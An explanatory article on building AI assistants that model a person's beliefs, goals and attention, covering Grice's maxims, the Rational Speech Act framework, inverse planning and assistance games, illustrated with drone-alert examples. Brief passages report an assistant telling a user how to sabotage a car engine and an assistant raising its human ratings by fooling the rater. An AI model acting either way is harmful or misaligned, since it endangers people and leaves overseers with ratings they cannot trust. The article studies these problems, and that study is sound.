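# AI partners built on cognitive models of human communication, and their use in vehicles, surgery and disaster response

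## What is the proposal, and what does it rest on?

Some AI researchers want assistants to have a cognitive model of the person they work with, meaning an explicit estimate of what that person believes, wants and can pay attention to. The assistant would choose each message by working out how that person would take it. People do this for each other all the time, mostly without noticing, and philosophers, linguists and psychologists have studied how since at least the 1970s. The newer goal is to build the same kind of reasoning into machines that work with people on the road, in operating rooms and in emergencies, where they have little time to listen.

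*Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with an operator who oversees a swarm of firefighting drones. RSA, the Rational Speech Act framework, is a mathematical model of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. Drone 2 runs into dangerously high wind, and shortly afterwards drone 3's battery is about to fail. An assistant can describe the wind problem precisely, but a precise message takes longer to deliver and delays the battery warning. If the operator has not been expecting the wind, a short alert could confuse them, so the longer message is worth the delay. If the operator has been expecting the wind but doesn't know about the battery, a short wind alert is enough, and the battery warning can come sooner. The best sequence of alerts therefore depends on what the operator already expects, even when the drones' problems are the same.

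The proposal is that a machine should decide what to tell someone by reasoning about that person as well as about the world. Das and colleagues say it should reason about the person's beliefs, goals and attentional limits. A system can model one of these without modelling the others.

A model of beliefs records what the person takes to be true, including mistakes such as User 2's assumption that drone 3 is fine. A model of goals records what the person wants to achieve. An operator who wants every drone home needs the battery warning sooner than one who would sacrifice a drone to keep a camera on the fire. A model of attentional limits covers how much the person can take in at once and how long one message keeps them from taking in the next.

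The system that Das and colleagues built covers these unevenly. It tracks an estimate of the operator's beliefs, and it counts an alert's length against it because nothing else can get through in the meantime. However, the designers set the goal in advance as awareness of whatever is currently dangerous, and the system does not infer what a particular operator wants.

### The ideas it borrows

The oldest ingredient is Paul Grice's account of ordinary conversation. Grice, a philosopher of language, observed that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. His cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute what the shared purpose of the talk requires at that stage. Under it he placed four categories of maxims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out:

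- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- Quality: try to say what is true.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver says he is low on gas, and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers, without being told, that the station is open, because he assumes the passer-by is trying to help and the answer would otherwise be useless. A short alert relies on the same kind of inference. The maxims can also conflict. A speaker who lacks the evidence for as full an answer as the listener wants has to fall short on either Quantity or Quality. In the drone scene, the conflict is between completeness and time.

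Under Grice's maxims, how much information is "required" depends on who is listening, but the maxims give no way to calculate it. That gap matters a good deal to an engineer, and a model of the listener is one way to fill it.

Such a model has to include common ground, the information that the parties to a conversation presume they share. The philosopher Stalnaker (2002) did much to develop the notion. Each new remark adds to or changes the common ground. Common ground requires more than two people happening to know the same thing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to be there and also count on the other expecting to be there. Similarly, User 2's advance knowledge of the wind is useful to the drone assistant only if the assistant has some reason to think User 2 has that knowledge.

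Theory of mind is the ability to represent what someone else believes, wants and knows. False beliefs are the hard cases. If an operator wrongly believes that drone 3 is fine, a system that stores only the state of the drones cannot represent that belief, so it cannot determine which warning would be new to the operator.

Situation awareness is a person's current and correct understanding of what is happening in the setting they monitor. Das and colleagues use it to measure success, judging alerts by how well they bring the operator's beliefs into line with the true state of the drones, especially where there is danger. The understanding has to be current because an operator who was right about a drone's battery two minutes ago may be wrong about it now.

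The last ingredient is Bayes' rule, a formula for how new evidence should change a person's beliefs. A prior belief is how probable the person considers a possibility before seeing the evidence, and a posterior belief is how probable they should consider it afterwards. The posterior for each possibility is its prior multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, divided by the sum of these products over all the possibilities.

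Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that drone 2 is in dangerous wind, and then its video picture starts to shake. In dangerous wind the picture shakes 90% of the time; otherwise it shakes 10% of the time. The posterior is

P(wind | shaking) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

A second operator, who initially put the chance of dangerous wind at 60%, sees the same shaking picture and ends up at 0.54 / 0.58, or about 93%. This evidence leaves the first operator in doubt and the second close to certain. Messages affect people in much the same way, so an assistant that ignores a person's prior can misjudge the effect of its own alert. The rule can be applied repeatedly, with the posterior after one piece of evidence serving as the prior for the next, so a system can in principle follow someone's beliefs through a series of events.

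### From maxims for chatbots to "thought partners"

Das and colleagues lean on two papers from 2024 for the general idea. They are quite different from each other.

In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues at IBM Research (2024) drew on Grice to argue that many familiar chatbot faults are breaches of conversational principles. A model breaches Quantity when it pads an answer to sound expert, and relevance (their name for Relation) when it guesses at an ambiguous question instead of asking what the user meant. They kept Grice's four maxims in a more prescriptive wording and added two, benevolence and transparency. Benevolence requires that a response neither do harm nor go along with harmful requests. Transparency requires speakers to be open about the limits of what they know, what they can do and what they are willing to discuss. They added transparency because,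 they argued, human raters had trained models out of admitting ignorance. When Google's LaMDA answered "I don't know" to a question about its favourite island, raters often marked it down, though the answer was accurate.

Miehling and colleagues also acknowledged Grice's critics. Some find the maxims too vague to use, and others doubt that they hold between unequal parties whose aims conflict. A person and a chatbot are hardly equals either, but Miehling and colleagues replied that the exchange is still cooperative, and that holding both sides to the same maxims makes each more predictable to the other.

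The experiment by Miehling and colleagues tested something narrower than their argument. They had three open models, two versions of Llama 3 and one Mixtral, label 1,000 conversation excerpts for breaches of twelve specific requirements, and they checked the labels against 50 excerpts that two of the authors had labelled by hand. The models tended to confuse one requirement with another. In one excerpt, a user asks which wires to cut to sabotage a car engine, and the assistant tells them. The reply is harmful but on topic, yet the larger Llama model marked it as off topic and gave a reason that was about harm. That model was least accurate on whether a response suited the recipient's level of understanding, the requirement closest to modelling a listener. Fifty excerpts is a small sample, and these models are long out of date. The experiment also measured only whether models can recognise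 a breach. Miehling and colleagues deliberately left aside whether models can keep to the maxims themselves, because so much depends on context. They also did not test whether people do better with an assistant that keeps to them.

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the case for modelling the person. They want "thought partners", systems that think with a person and are more than tools. They argue that such a partner should understand the person's goals, plans, resource limits and beliefs, including false ones, and that the person should be able to understand it in turn. Both should work from a shared and accurate picture of the world.

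How to build such partners is contentious. One approach is to train large models on ever more human text and feedback and expect understanding to emerge. Collins and colleagues think the result may be brittle, and that designers should build explicit models of the task, the world and the human, with Bayesian inference as the common framework. Some of the systems they describe still use a language model as a component. They also think machines can predict human error. On the view they call resource-rationality, people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, so their mistakes have a pattern. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that some cognitive scientists disagree with some of these theories, but defend them as useful for engineering.

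The paper by Collins and colleagues is a Perspective, a journal format for argued opinion, and its evidence consists of case studies. WatChat explains to programmers why a program behaved oddly. It infers which misconception would have made the result surprising and gives an explanation that corrects it. CLIPS infers the goal behind a request. For example, if it is asked to prepare the vegetables while someone else kneads dough, it infers that the shared goal is pizza and acts accordingly. These cases show that one can build such systems for contained tasks. For medicine, Collins and colleagues offer a vision and say that no system yet meets their criteria. They discuss diagnosis and treatment planning but don't mention surgical robots.

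### The step to cars, surgeons and disaster drones

Citing Miehling and colleagues, Das and colleagues write that agents with cognitive models of human communication, able to reason about a partner's beliefs, goals and attentional limits, can enable uniquely sophisticated partnerships. They add that this ability becomes increasingly necessary as AI moves from screens into high-stakes, changing environments, and they give three examples with one citation each: autonomous vehicles in urban traffic, robotic surgeons that adapt to complications, and drones that coordinate disaster responses. The citations are worth checking because a reader could easily take them for evidence.

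Miehling and colleagues did not build the kind of agent that Das and colleagues describe. Like Das and colleagues, they argued that a good response fits its recipient, but their work includes no way to estimate what a partner believes or can attend to. They planned to use the maxims to detect breakdowns in conversation, guide human labellers and write rules for training. They barely discuss physical settings. Under their transparency maxim, they give bodily action as an example of what a language model cannot do and should not pretend to do. They mention self-driving cars only in a reference on politeness and drivers' trust.

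The paper cited for vehicles is *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, in which Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) studied typed conversations about matching reviewers to conference papers, planning a day out in a city, and booking flights for a group. They collected 409 dialogues between people, then had 13 participants work with GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. The conversations with GPT-3 were longer and led to worse decisions than those with human assistants. The paper is relevant to the general proposal because each party holds information that the other lacks, talking takes effort, and a good assistant works out what its partner already knows. But none of the tasks involves driving. The closest they come to urban traffic is the travel time between stops on an itinerary, and the facts of each problem stay fixed while the parties talk, whereas conditions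 on a road keep changing.

The surgical citation is even less relevant. *Medical drones* (Sigari and Biberthaler, 2021) is a three-page overview for trauma surgeons of aircraft that carry blood, medicines, defibrillators and patients. It does not discuss surgical robots or how a machine should communicate with a surgical team. Sigari and Biberthaler call their outlook on medical transport very optimistic and concede that "no scientific data are available to prove this prophecy".

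The firefighting citation fits best, since it at least concerns drones and the people who might use them in emergencies. It refers to *An Exploratory Study of the Use of Drones for Assisting Firefighters* (2019), a full conference paper. Khan and Neustaedter (2019) also wrote a short workshop version of the study, *Exploring Drones to Assist Firefighters During Emergencies*, which reports interviews with eight firefighters and twelve people who had called the emergency number. They chose everyday emergencies such as house fires and car accidents, and expressly excluded disaster response. Participants watched video clips and discussed what they would want from a drone, but none of them worked with an autonomous drone, let alone one that modelled its user.

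This is a minor fault, since introductions often cite loosely and the mathematics in the rest of the paper does not depend on these references. The claim about vehicles, surgery and disaster response, which began as a motivation for the simulation work, is also plausible, because drivers, surgeons and fire commanders all have more to watch than they can attend to. But it is still only a reasonable guess about three very different jobs. Supporting it would require comparing, in each job, people who work with an assistant that models them and people who work with one that does not. Das and colleagues made their own comparison in 800 simulated drone scenarios with simulated operators, while Collins and colleagues hold that any test of a thought partner has to include interaction.

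## How can choosing and understanding words be treated as rational inference?

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, offers a way to calculate what Grice's maxims leave to the speaker's judgement. A listener uses Bayes' rule to infer from a message what the speaker probably meant. A speaker works out in advance what the listener would infer from each available message, and looks for one that will probably get the meaning across without taking too much effort to say.

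Because each party reasons about the other, the reasoning could in principle go on for ever. RSA starts from an imaginary speaker or listener who knows what the words mean but doesn't think about the other party. Every other speaker or listener in the model reasons about a simpler one.

### The three layers

Das and colleagues start with a speaker. In the formulas below, u is a message (an "utterance") and p is what it refers to, such as drone 3's low battery.

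The literal speaker, S₀, says anything true. If several messages are true of p, this speaker is equally likely to use each of them:

S₀(u | p) = 1 / (number of messages true of p), or 0 if u is not true of p.

The pragmatic listener, L₁, hears u and assumes that it came from a literal speaker. For each possible meaning, the listener multiplies the chance that such a speaker would have said u by the prior belief in that meaning:

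L₁(p | u) ∝ S₀(u | p) × P(p).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; dividing by the sum, as in Bayes' rule, gives the probabilities.

The pragmatic speaker, S₂, chooses a message for this listener. Each message has a score, called its utility:

U(u, p) = log L₁(p | u) − C(u).

The natural logarithm is 0 when the listener is certain to understand, and it falls further below 0 as misunderstanding becomes more likely. C(u) is the cost of the message, which can stand for effort or for the time it takes to say. The last step turns utilities into probabilities of choosing each message:

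S₂(u | p) ∝ exp(α × U(u, p)).

Here α is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly the speaker favours the message with the higher utility.

Many researchers begin with a listener instead. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out a version in which a literal listener believes the literal meaning of a message, a speaker chooses words for that listener, and a pragmatic listener interprets the speaker's choice. The pragmatic listener assumes that the speaker is trying to be informative, whereas the listener in Das and colleagues' model assumes only that the speaker is truthful. Much of the argument over the experiments depends on that difference.

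Scontras and colleagues also show that the formulas closely follow Grice's maxims. If the literal listener has no prior expectations, the speaker's preference for a message breaks down into three factors: whether it is true, how many possibilities it rules out, and how little effort it takes to produce. These correspond to Quality, Quantity and Manner. Truth takes priority, as it does for Grice, because the speaker never picks a false message when a true one is available, however low α is. The basic model has no separate factor for Relation.

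### Full alert or short alert?

Suppose drone 3's battery is low, and the operator knows that only drones 2 and 3 could have this problem. The assistant can say "battery low" or "drone 3, battery low". The short version is an underspecified message because it is true but could describe either drone. The operator is certain to understand the full version, but it carries a penalty that is 0.4 higher.

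The first operator has no expectation and gives each drone a probability of 0.5. Two messages are true of each drone, the short one and that drone's own full one, so a literal speaker would use the short one half the time in either case. The probability that this operator understands "battery low" correctly is

L₁(drone 3 | "battery low") = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The second operator already expects trouble with drone 3 and gives it a prior of 0.9. For this operator the result is

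L₁(drone 3 | "battery low") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The utilities then favour different messages:

| Operator | Utility of "battery low" | Utility of "drone 3, battery low" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation | log 0.5 = −0.69 | log 1 − 0.4 = −0.4 | Full message |
| Expects drone 3 | log 0.9 = −0.11 | log 1 − 0.4 = −0.4 | Short message |

The switch comes at a prior of about 0.67, because log 0.67 is about −0.4. If the operator is more confident than that about drone 3, the extra words are not worth adding. This threshold depends on the cost of 0.4, which is made up for the example, and a realistic figure is hard to set. For this reason, Das and colleagues dropped the fixed cost and count the time an alert takes instead.

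The rationality parameter determines how reliably the speaker chooses the better message. At α = 0, the speaker picks at random among the true messages. At α = 1, the value Frank and Goodman used, the speaker in this example chooses the better message only 57% of the time with either operator. This rises to 81% at α = 5 and about 95% at α = 10. Some randomness makes sense in a model of human speech, since people don't always choose the best words. There is no reason to design a machine to choose the worse message, and Das and colleagues' system takes the message with the highest score.

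In this example the literal speaker has no effect on the listener's answer, because the two 0.5s cancel and leave only the prior. Reasoning about the speaker matters when there are more ways to express one meaning than the other. Suppose the assistant also has a buzzer that means only "drone 2's battery". A literal speaker would now say "battery low" a third of the time for drone 2 but still half the time for drone 3. An operator who takes this into account, and who initially considers both drones equally likely, gives drone 3 a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6, because the buzzer might well have sounded if drone 2's battery were low.

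So a listener can draw on what they already expected and on what the speaker could have said but didn't, as well as on the literal meaning. Most of the dispute about RSA concerns the alternatives the speaker didn't use.

### Do people reason this way?

Much of the evidence comes from reference games. In these games, two players see the same set of objects, one describes a target, and the other guesses which object it is (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, 2022).

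In Frank and Goodman's version, the objects might be a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may use only one word. If the speaker says "blue", a literal listener would consider the two blue objects equally likely. But a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. With α = 1, an informative speaker says "blue" a third of the time when referring to the circle and half the time when referring to the blue square. Scontras and colleagues calculate that a pragmatic listener therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. A strong enough prior can reverse this ranking. If the listener already thought the speaker was three times as likely to mean the circle as the blue square, the circle's probability would be about 0.67.

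*Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Frank and Goodman tested these predictions. Each participant completed one trial online. Some bet on which word they would use for a given object. Others bet on which object a speaker meant by an unfamiliar word, which gave a measure of the prior. A third group did the same with a real word. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and at 0.99 with the listeners'. Without the trials where the model predicted 0% or 100%, the correlation for listeners was still 0.87.

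These figures are remarkable for such a simple model, but Frank and Goodman did not compare it with a simpler one. Sikos and colleagues found that about a third of the trials were trivial, because the word fitted only one object. In about another 40%, reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity. Only about 17% were like the "blue" example, where thinking about the speaker's alternatives could single out the target.

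Their own comparison model was a literal listener with priors, which keeps the objects that the word fits and chooses among them according to the prior alone. In their first experiment, with 3,374 participants and 24 kinds of trial, this model correlated with people's choices slightly better than RSA did (0.89 against 0.87). The gap was wider on the eight kinds of trial where the two models disagreed (0.84 against 0.69).

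In one type of scene, participants saw two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and were given the word "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would have said "mitt", so reasoning about the speaker points to the boots. Yet 79% of participants chose the mitt, which stood out as the only one of its kind. RSA predicted this too, but only because its prior outweighed its account of the speaker. When Sikos and colleagues gave RSA a flat prior in scenes like this one, its predictions were almost the exact opposite of people's choices, with a correlation of −0.99.

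In the classic scenes, where a listener could work out the answer, participants in the first experiment split about evenly between the two possible objects. In the second experiment, 64% of those who saw a colour word chose the object that RSA favours, but only 45% did with a shape word. Neither model explains the difference. In a third experiment, Sikos and colleagues tried to make participants care more by telling them they had to help a bomb squad officer disarm a bomb. Participants found the task more engaging, but the pattern was much the same. Across the three experiments, the researchers found evidence of reasoning about an informative speaker in only two of the 24 kinds of trial.

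The model predicted speakers' choices much better than listeners'. Its predictions correlated with speakers' word choices at 0.93, and speakers strongly preferred the more informative word when there was one. It seems that speakers consider what the listener has to work out when they choose words, and that listeners in these games seldom assume they do.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The trouble with a good score is that people may have reached it in some other way. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result* *of Successful Reasoning*, asked participants why they had chosen as they did. (Demberg is also one of the authors of the drone system, so the doubts come partly from people who use RSA themselves.)

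Their game had three creatures wearing hats or scarves, and the sender's message was a picture of one feature. In a simple trial, the message was a red hat, which both a robot and a green monster were wearing. The sender could have sent a picture of the green monster but had no picture of the robot, so the red hat probably meant the robot. Complex trials required a second step of the same kind of reasoning.

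In a replication of an earlier study, participants explained 27.5% of their correct answers on simple trials by something other than guessing or the expected reasoning. Most of these participants had relied on visual resemblance, such as the robot's hat facing the same way as the hat in the message. Judged by their scores alone, most of the participants who gave such explanations would have appeared to reason soundly.

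Mayn and Demberg changed the game to see how much such accidents mattered. They measured how much better people did on simple trials than on complex ones, in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means no difference. In the replication, the advantage was 2.16. When they swapped which features had messages, so that the odd creature out was no longer the right answer, the advantage fell to 0.46, which they could not distinguish from zero. In another version, every feature had its own message, which made the simple trials impossible to solve by reasoning. People still picked the creature counted as correct often enough to give an advantage of 1.15.

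The fourth version replaced the creatures with coloured shapes. Hardly anyone gave an irrelevant reason, and the advantage was 1.24, close to the original study's 1.28. So the effect is real, although the creature pictures had made some individuals look better at the task than they were. Mayn and Demberg admit that people's explanations afterwards are not always accurate, but those who described the correct reasoning also answered more consistently when they saw a trial again.

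People found the second step harder. Across all four experiments, 88 participants gave the correct reasoning for a simple trial and 53 said they had guessed, compared with 52 and 90 for a complex trial. In a doctoral dissertation, Mayn found that logical reasoning and theory of mind predicted performance in such games, but working memory did not. An average over all participants therefore mixes people who reason about the speaker with people who don't.

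### What defenders of RSA can answer

One reply is that a single online trial imitates conversation poorly. Frank and his colleagues have conceded that the format removes much of the context that leads people to draw such inferences. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why speakers with equally little context chose informative words.

RSA's supporters can also cite Goodman and Frank's argument, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, that extended versions explain vagueness, hyperbole, irony and metaphor. A literal listener with priors explains little of this, since the literal meaning of an ironic remark is not what the speaker means. Sikos and colleagues acknowledge that their doubts concern one-word reference games.

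They also suggest a way to reconcile the two models. RSA may describe what an ideal listener should work out, while real people, with limited time and attention, make do with the literal meaning and their expectations. This is reasonable as a theory of language, but it is less useful to an engineer, who has to predict what an actual operator will understand while several drones are in trouble.

Other tests have led researchers to repair the model. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, studied sentences such as "Mary came", which people usually take to mean that only Mary came. If Peter nearly always goes where Mary goes, a speaker who wants to report that she came alone should say so explicitly, because "Mary came" would suggest that Peter came too. The basic model makes this sensible prediction, but it also predicts that speakers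 will use "Mary came" to convey that both came.

Cremers and colleagues found that prior beliefs affected which message people chose, but found no sign that people used or understood "Mary came" in the second way. The models that fitted best treated "only Mary" as nearly part of the sentence's meaning. A drone assistant that relied on the basic model could make a similar mistake with an operator who expected drones 2 and 3 to fail together. It might report only that drone 2 had failed, expecting the operator to infer that drone 3 had too, but the operator would more likely conclude that drone 3 was fine.

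### How many layers are worth having?

The mathematics allows any number of layers. One reason to stop early is that each layer requires more computation and a more sophisticated model of the other party, as *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) points out. Das and colleagues stop at the pragmatic speaker, citing earlier work that suggests a depth of two captures most of the benefit.

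Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, give a further reason. Many researchers had assumed that each round of mutual reasoning would make communication more successful, or at least no worse. Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that this is not guaranteed. What the rounds of RSA improve is the sum

H(u | p) + α × (expected utility).

H(u | p), the conditional entropy, measures how random the speaker's choice of words is once the meaning is fixed. Choosing words precisely takes effort, so on this account a more random choice takes less effort. The sum can rise while expected utility falls. In one simulation, further rounds raised expected utility when α was 1.2 and lowered it when α was 0.9.

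They also proposed a variant based on rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with compressing a signal while losing as little of value as possible. In this variant, speaker and listener together minimise

I(p; u) − α × (expected utility),

where I(p; u) is the mutual information, roughly the number of bits about the meaning that the messages have to carry. The speaker's rule changes only slightly. The speaker multiplies exp(α × U) by how often he or she uses that message overall, so habitual phrases get an advantage, and recalculates this frequency in every round. The change removes a bias in RSA towards choosing words at random.

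Zaslavsky and colleagues compared both versions with data from an earlier reference game. RSA's best correlation with people's choices was 0.98, after one round with α = 0.9. The variant's best was 0.97, after five rounds with α = 1.2, so the results don't favour either version. With both, the fit generally improved over the first few rounds and then got worse, which is another reason not to add more rounds. The comparison also doesn't resolve the criticism from Sikos and colleagues, since both versions assume a listener who thinks about an informative speaker.

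### What an alerting system needs

The dispute is less worrying for people who build alerts than it first looks. There is good evidence that people use prior expectations, both in what listeners choose and, as Cremers and colleagues found, in what speakers say. The evidence that listeners also reason about what else the speaker could have said is weaker, especially when that reasoning takes more than one step.

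The drone system mostly needs the well-supported part. Das and colleagues call their listener "pragmatic", but its formula is the same as that of the "literal listener" that Sikos and colleagues used as a baseline. Both assume a speaker who is equally likely to say any true thing. When every fault has the same kinds of alert available, this listener goes by the literal meaning and the prior alone, as in the battery example. The machine, as speaker, does the more demanding reasoning. The operator has only to complete a short alert from what he or she already expects, and participants did so when Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested the idea in *Must AI Spell It Out?*

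However, the prior must be accurate. In Sikos and colleagues' experiments, it reflected what caught people's eye as well as what they knew. An operator might therefore think an ambiguous alert refers to a drone with a conspicuous reading on the screen when it refers to another. If an assistant assumes an operator's prior is 0.9 when it is 0.5, it will choose "battery low" and be wrong half the time about how the operator interprets it.

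The other practical limit is that someone has to list the possible messages, because RSA compares each message with its alternatives. In the drone example, adding one buzzer raised the probability that "battery low" meant drone 3 from 50% to 60%, although the drones were the same. Cremers and colleagues note that any workable model has a finite set of messages, and that leaving one out amounts to giving it an infinite cost. *Looking forward* (2025), a discussion of linguistic theory and methods, calls the reliance on toy domains with few meanings and alternatives a major shortcoming of RSA models.

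A fixed list of messages is easier to accept for alerts than for conversation, because a control room may need only a few dozen, which its staff can learn. But Das and colleagues wrote their drone alerts by hand, and they name this as the main drawback of their approach. If nobody thought to include a fault, the system has no alert for it, however well it models its operator. They suggest combining RSA with neural language models so that designers would have to write less of the list themselves. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) extends RSA to dialogue over several turns.

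## How could a machine estimate what a person wants, believes and has noticed?

An assistant that relies on an operator to infer the rest of a message like "battery low" has to know what that operator already expects. The earlier examples supplied this expectation as a number. In practice, the machine has to estimate it from what the person does, says, hears and looks at.

Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish two kinds of model in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. A forward model predicts what someone will do from their beliefs, goals and desires, and an inverse model infers them from what the person did. The inverse model needs a forward model because an action is evidence of a goal only if people with that goal are more likely than others to take it. Engineers sometimes ask Ho and Griffiths for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into a control system,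 and they have to reply that there isn't one. Only partial models exist, and those for goals are the most advanced.

### Goals

Inverse planning means working back from what a person does or says to the goals and beliefs that would make it sensible. For goals, it is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(actions, words | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose a fire commander wants to search the north wing of a building, search the south wing, or fight a fire in the north wing, and the assistant considers these goals equally likely. The commander flies a drone north and says "send the thermal camera". The table uses made-up probabilities for the flight and the request under each goal. It also assumes that the two are independent once the goal is fixed, so their probabilities can be multiplied.

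| Goal | Flies north | Asks for thermal camera | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search north wing | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 77% |
| Search south wing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Fight fire in north wing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 13% |

The assistant could not tell from the flight alone whether the commander's goal was to search the north wing or respond to a fire there (47% each). The words alone made a search likely but left two wings equally probable (46% each). Combining the flight and the words made a search of the north wing much more likely than any other goal.

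In a real system, these likelihoods come from a planner, a program that works out what it would cost to reach each goal by each available action. The usual assumption is that people mostly choose the cheaper way, but not always:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal that way).

Here β plays the same role as the rationality parameter α in RSA. If the direct route to the north wing costs 10 and a detour costs 12, someone with β = 1 takes the direct route 88% of the time, and someone with β = 0.1 takes it only 55% of the time. The assistant therefore has good reason to suspect a different goal if the first person takes the detour, but learns very little if the second person does.

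Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, used this approach to build CLIPS, the system that inferred a plan for pizza from a request for vegetables. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both partners and mentions only a few important steps aloud. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to summarize steps from that plan with the sentence they actually said. CLIPS, not the language model, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that are still possible.

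When CLIPS infers a person's plan, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues exclude its own actions from the evidence. Otherwise, its inaction so far would count as evidence that the person's goal needed no help, and it might continue to do nothing.

The main test of CLIPS was a puzzle in which a player tries to reach one of four gems, often behind locked doors. In one problem, the player asks for a red key when there are three, and CLIPS picks up the one that fits the player's apparent route. In another, the player asks for a single red key but needs two, so CLIPS fetches both. When the player asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, CLIPS opens the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, the safer choice while it is unsure which gem the player wants. Other problems involved household tasks. In one, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant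 has to work out that this means three of each.

Across 30 gem puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 when it used only the words and 0.31 when it used only the actions. A perfect score was impossible because some goals could not be told apart. The 100 people whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked to judge the puzzles averaged 0.67, and their opinions about how best to help had a correlation of 0.96 with CLIPS's choices. GPT-4V, an early model that accepted images as well as text, averaged 0.29. In 25 household problems, CLIPS averaged 0.63, compared with 0.37 for words alone and 0.25 for actions alone.

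However, the 100 people only watched and gave their opinions. The player whom CLIPS helped was a program that followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS expects, so the test gives little evidence of how well CLIPS would help people who plan differently or give muddled instructions. CLIPS had few goals to consider, either four gems or between 6 and 12 household tasks, and it checked every one. *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (Zhi-Xuan, 2025) reports that a related method can handle hundreds of goals faster than real time and cope with mistakes people make because their planning is limited. CLIPS also can't ask a question when it is unsure, as a person often would.

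CLIPS approximately solves what researchers call an assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine act in the same setting and share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to learn the person's goal from their actions and words, and to help while it is still unsure. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games avoid a weakness of training assistants on human ratings, which an assistant can raise by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the person's actual goal.

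Earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which a person builds a house in Minecraft from a plan that the assistant cannot see. They needed a simulated builder to train the assistant, so they compared eight with real players. After ten minutes, real players had finished 80% of a house on average. Two simulated builders that aimed to act nearly optimally had finished 99% and 100%. Builders that only imitated recordings of real players predicted individual moves well, but their small errors added up, and the best of them had finished only 41%. Builders that combined imitation with planning came much closer to real players, finishing up to 75%.

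The assistant also helped real people after training with one of these combined builders as its partner. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. This is stronger evidence than the CLIPS test because real people received the help. But the task was still only a game, where a wrong guess does little harm beyond the effort of removing a block.

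Combining theory with data also helps outside Minecraft. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how people choose between gambles. With data on only 90 pairs of gambles, models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. Later researchers collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, and a neural network with no psychological theory built in then beat every existing theory. But a mixture of classic theories did equally well with far less data. A designer who can record only a handful of drone operators or surgical teams would probably do better to start from a theory of how people decide.

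### Beliefs

A false belief can be harder to detect than a goal. An operator who wrongly thinks drone 3 is fine leaves it alone, as they would if it were fine. Their behaviour may not reveal the mistake until the drone falls.

Researchers usually find out what people believe by pausing a simulation and asking them what is happening and what will happen next. Many real operations can't be paused, as *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) points out, so a machine has to estimate beliefs from indirect evidence.

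Das and colleagues do this separately for each fact about the drones. They describe the result as an approximation, since nobody can observe a real user's beliefs directly. Each alert changes the estimated probability that the operator gives to the true value:

new belief in the true value = a + (1 − a) × old belief in it.

Here a stands for attention, the probability that the operator takes in that fact after the alert. Suppose drone 3's battery is low, but the operator thinks there is only a 10% chance of this. After an alert with a = 0.5, the estimate of the operator's belief is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A second alert with the same a raises it to 0.775. If someone then replaces the battery and the operator doesn't notice, a is 0 and the estimate stays at 0.775, although the battery is now full. The system can therefore represent a belief that was right but is now out of date.

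The formula needs a starting value, which Das and colleagues supplied themselves in the simulations. Their simulated users began with 10% to 80% correct beliefs about the facts that would become critical, and the full version of the assistant knew exactly what each user believed, which no assistant knows outside a simulation.

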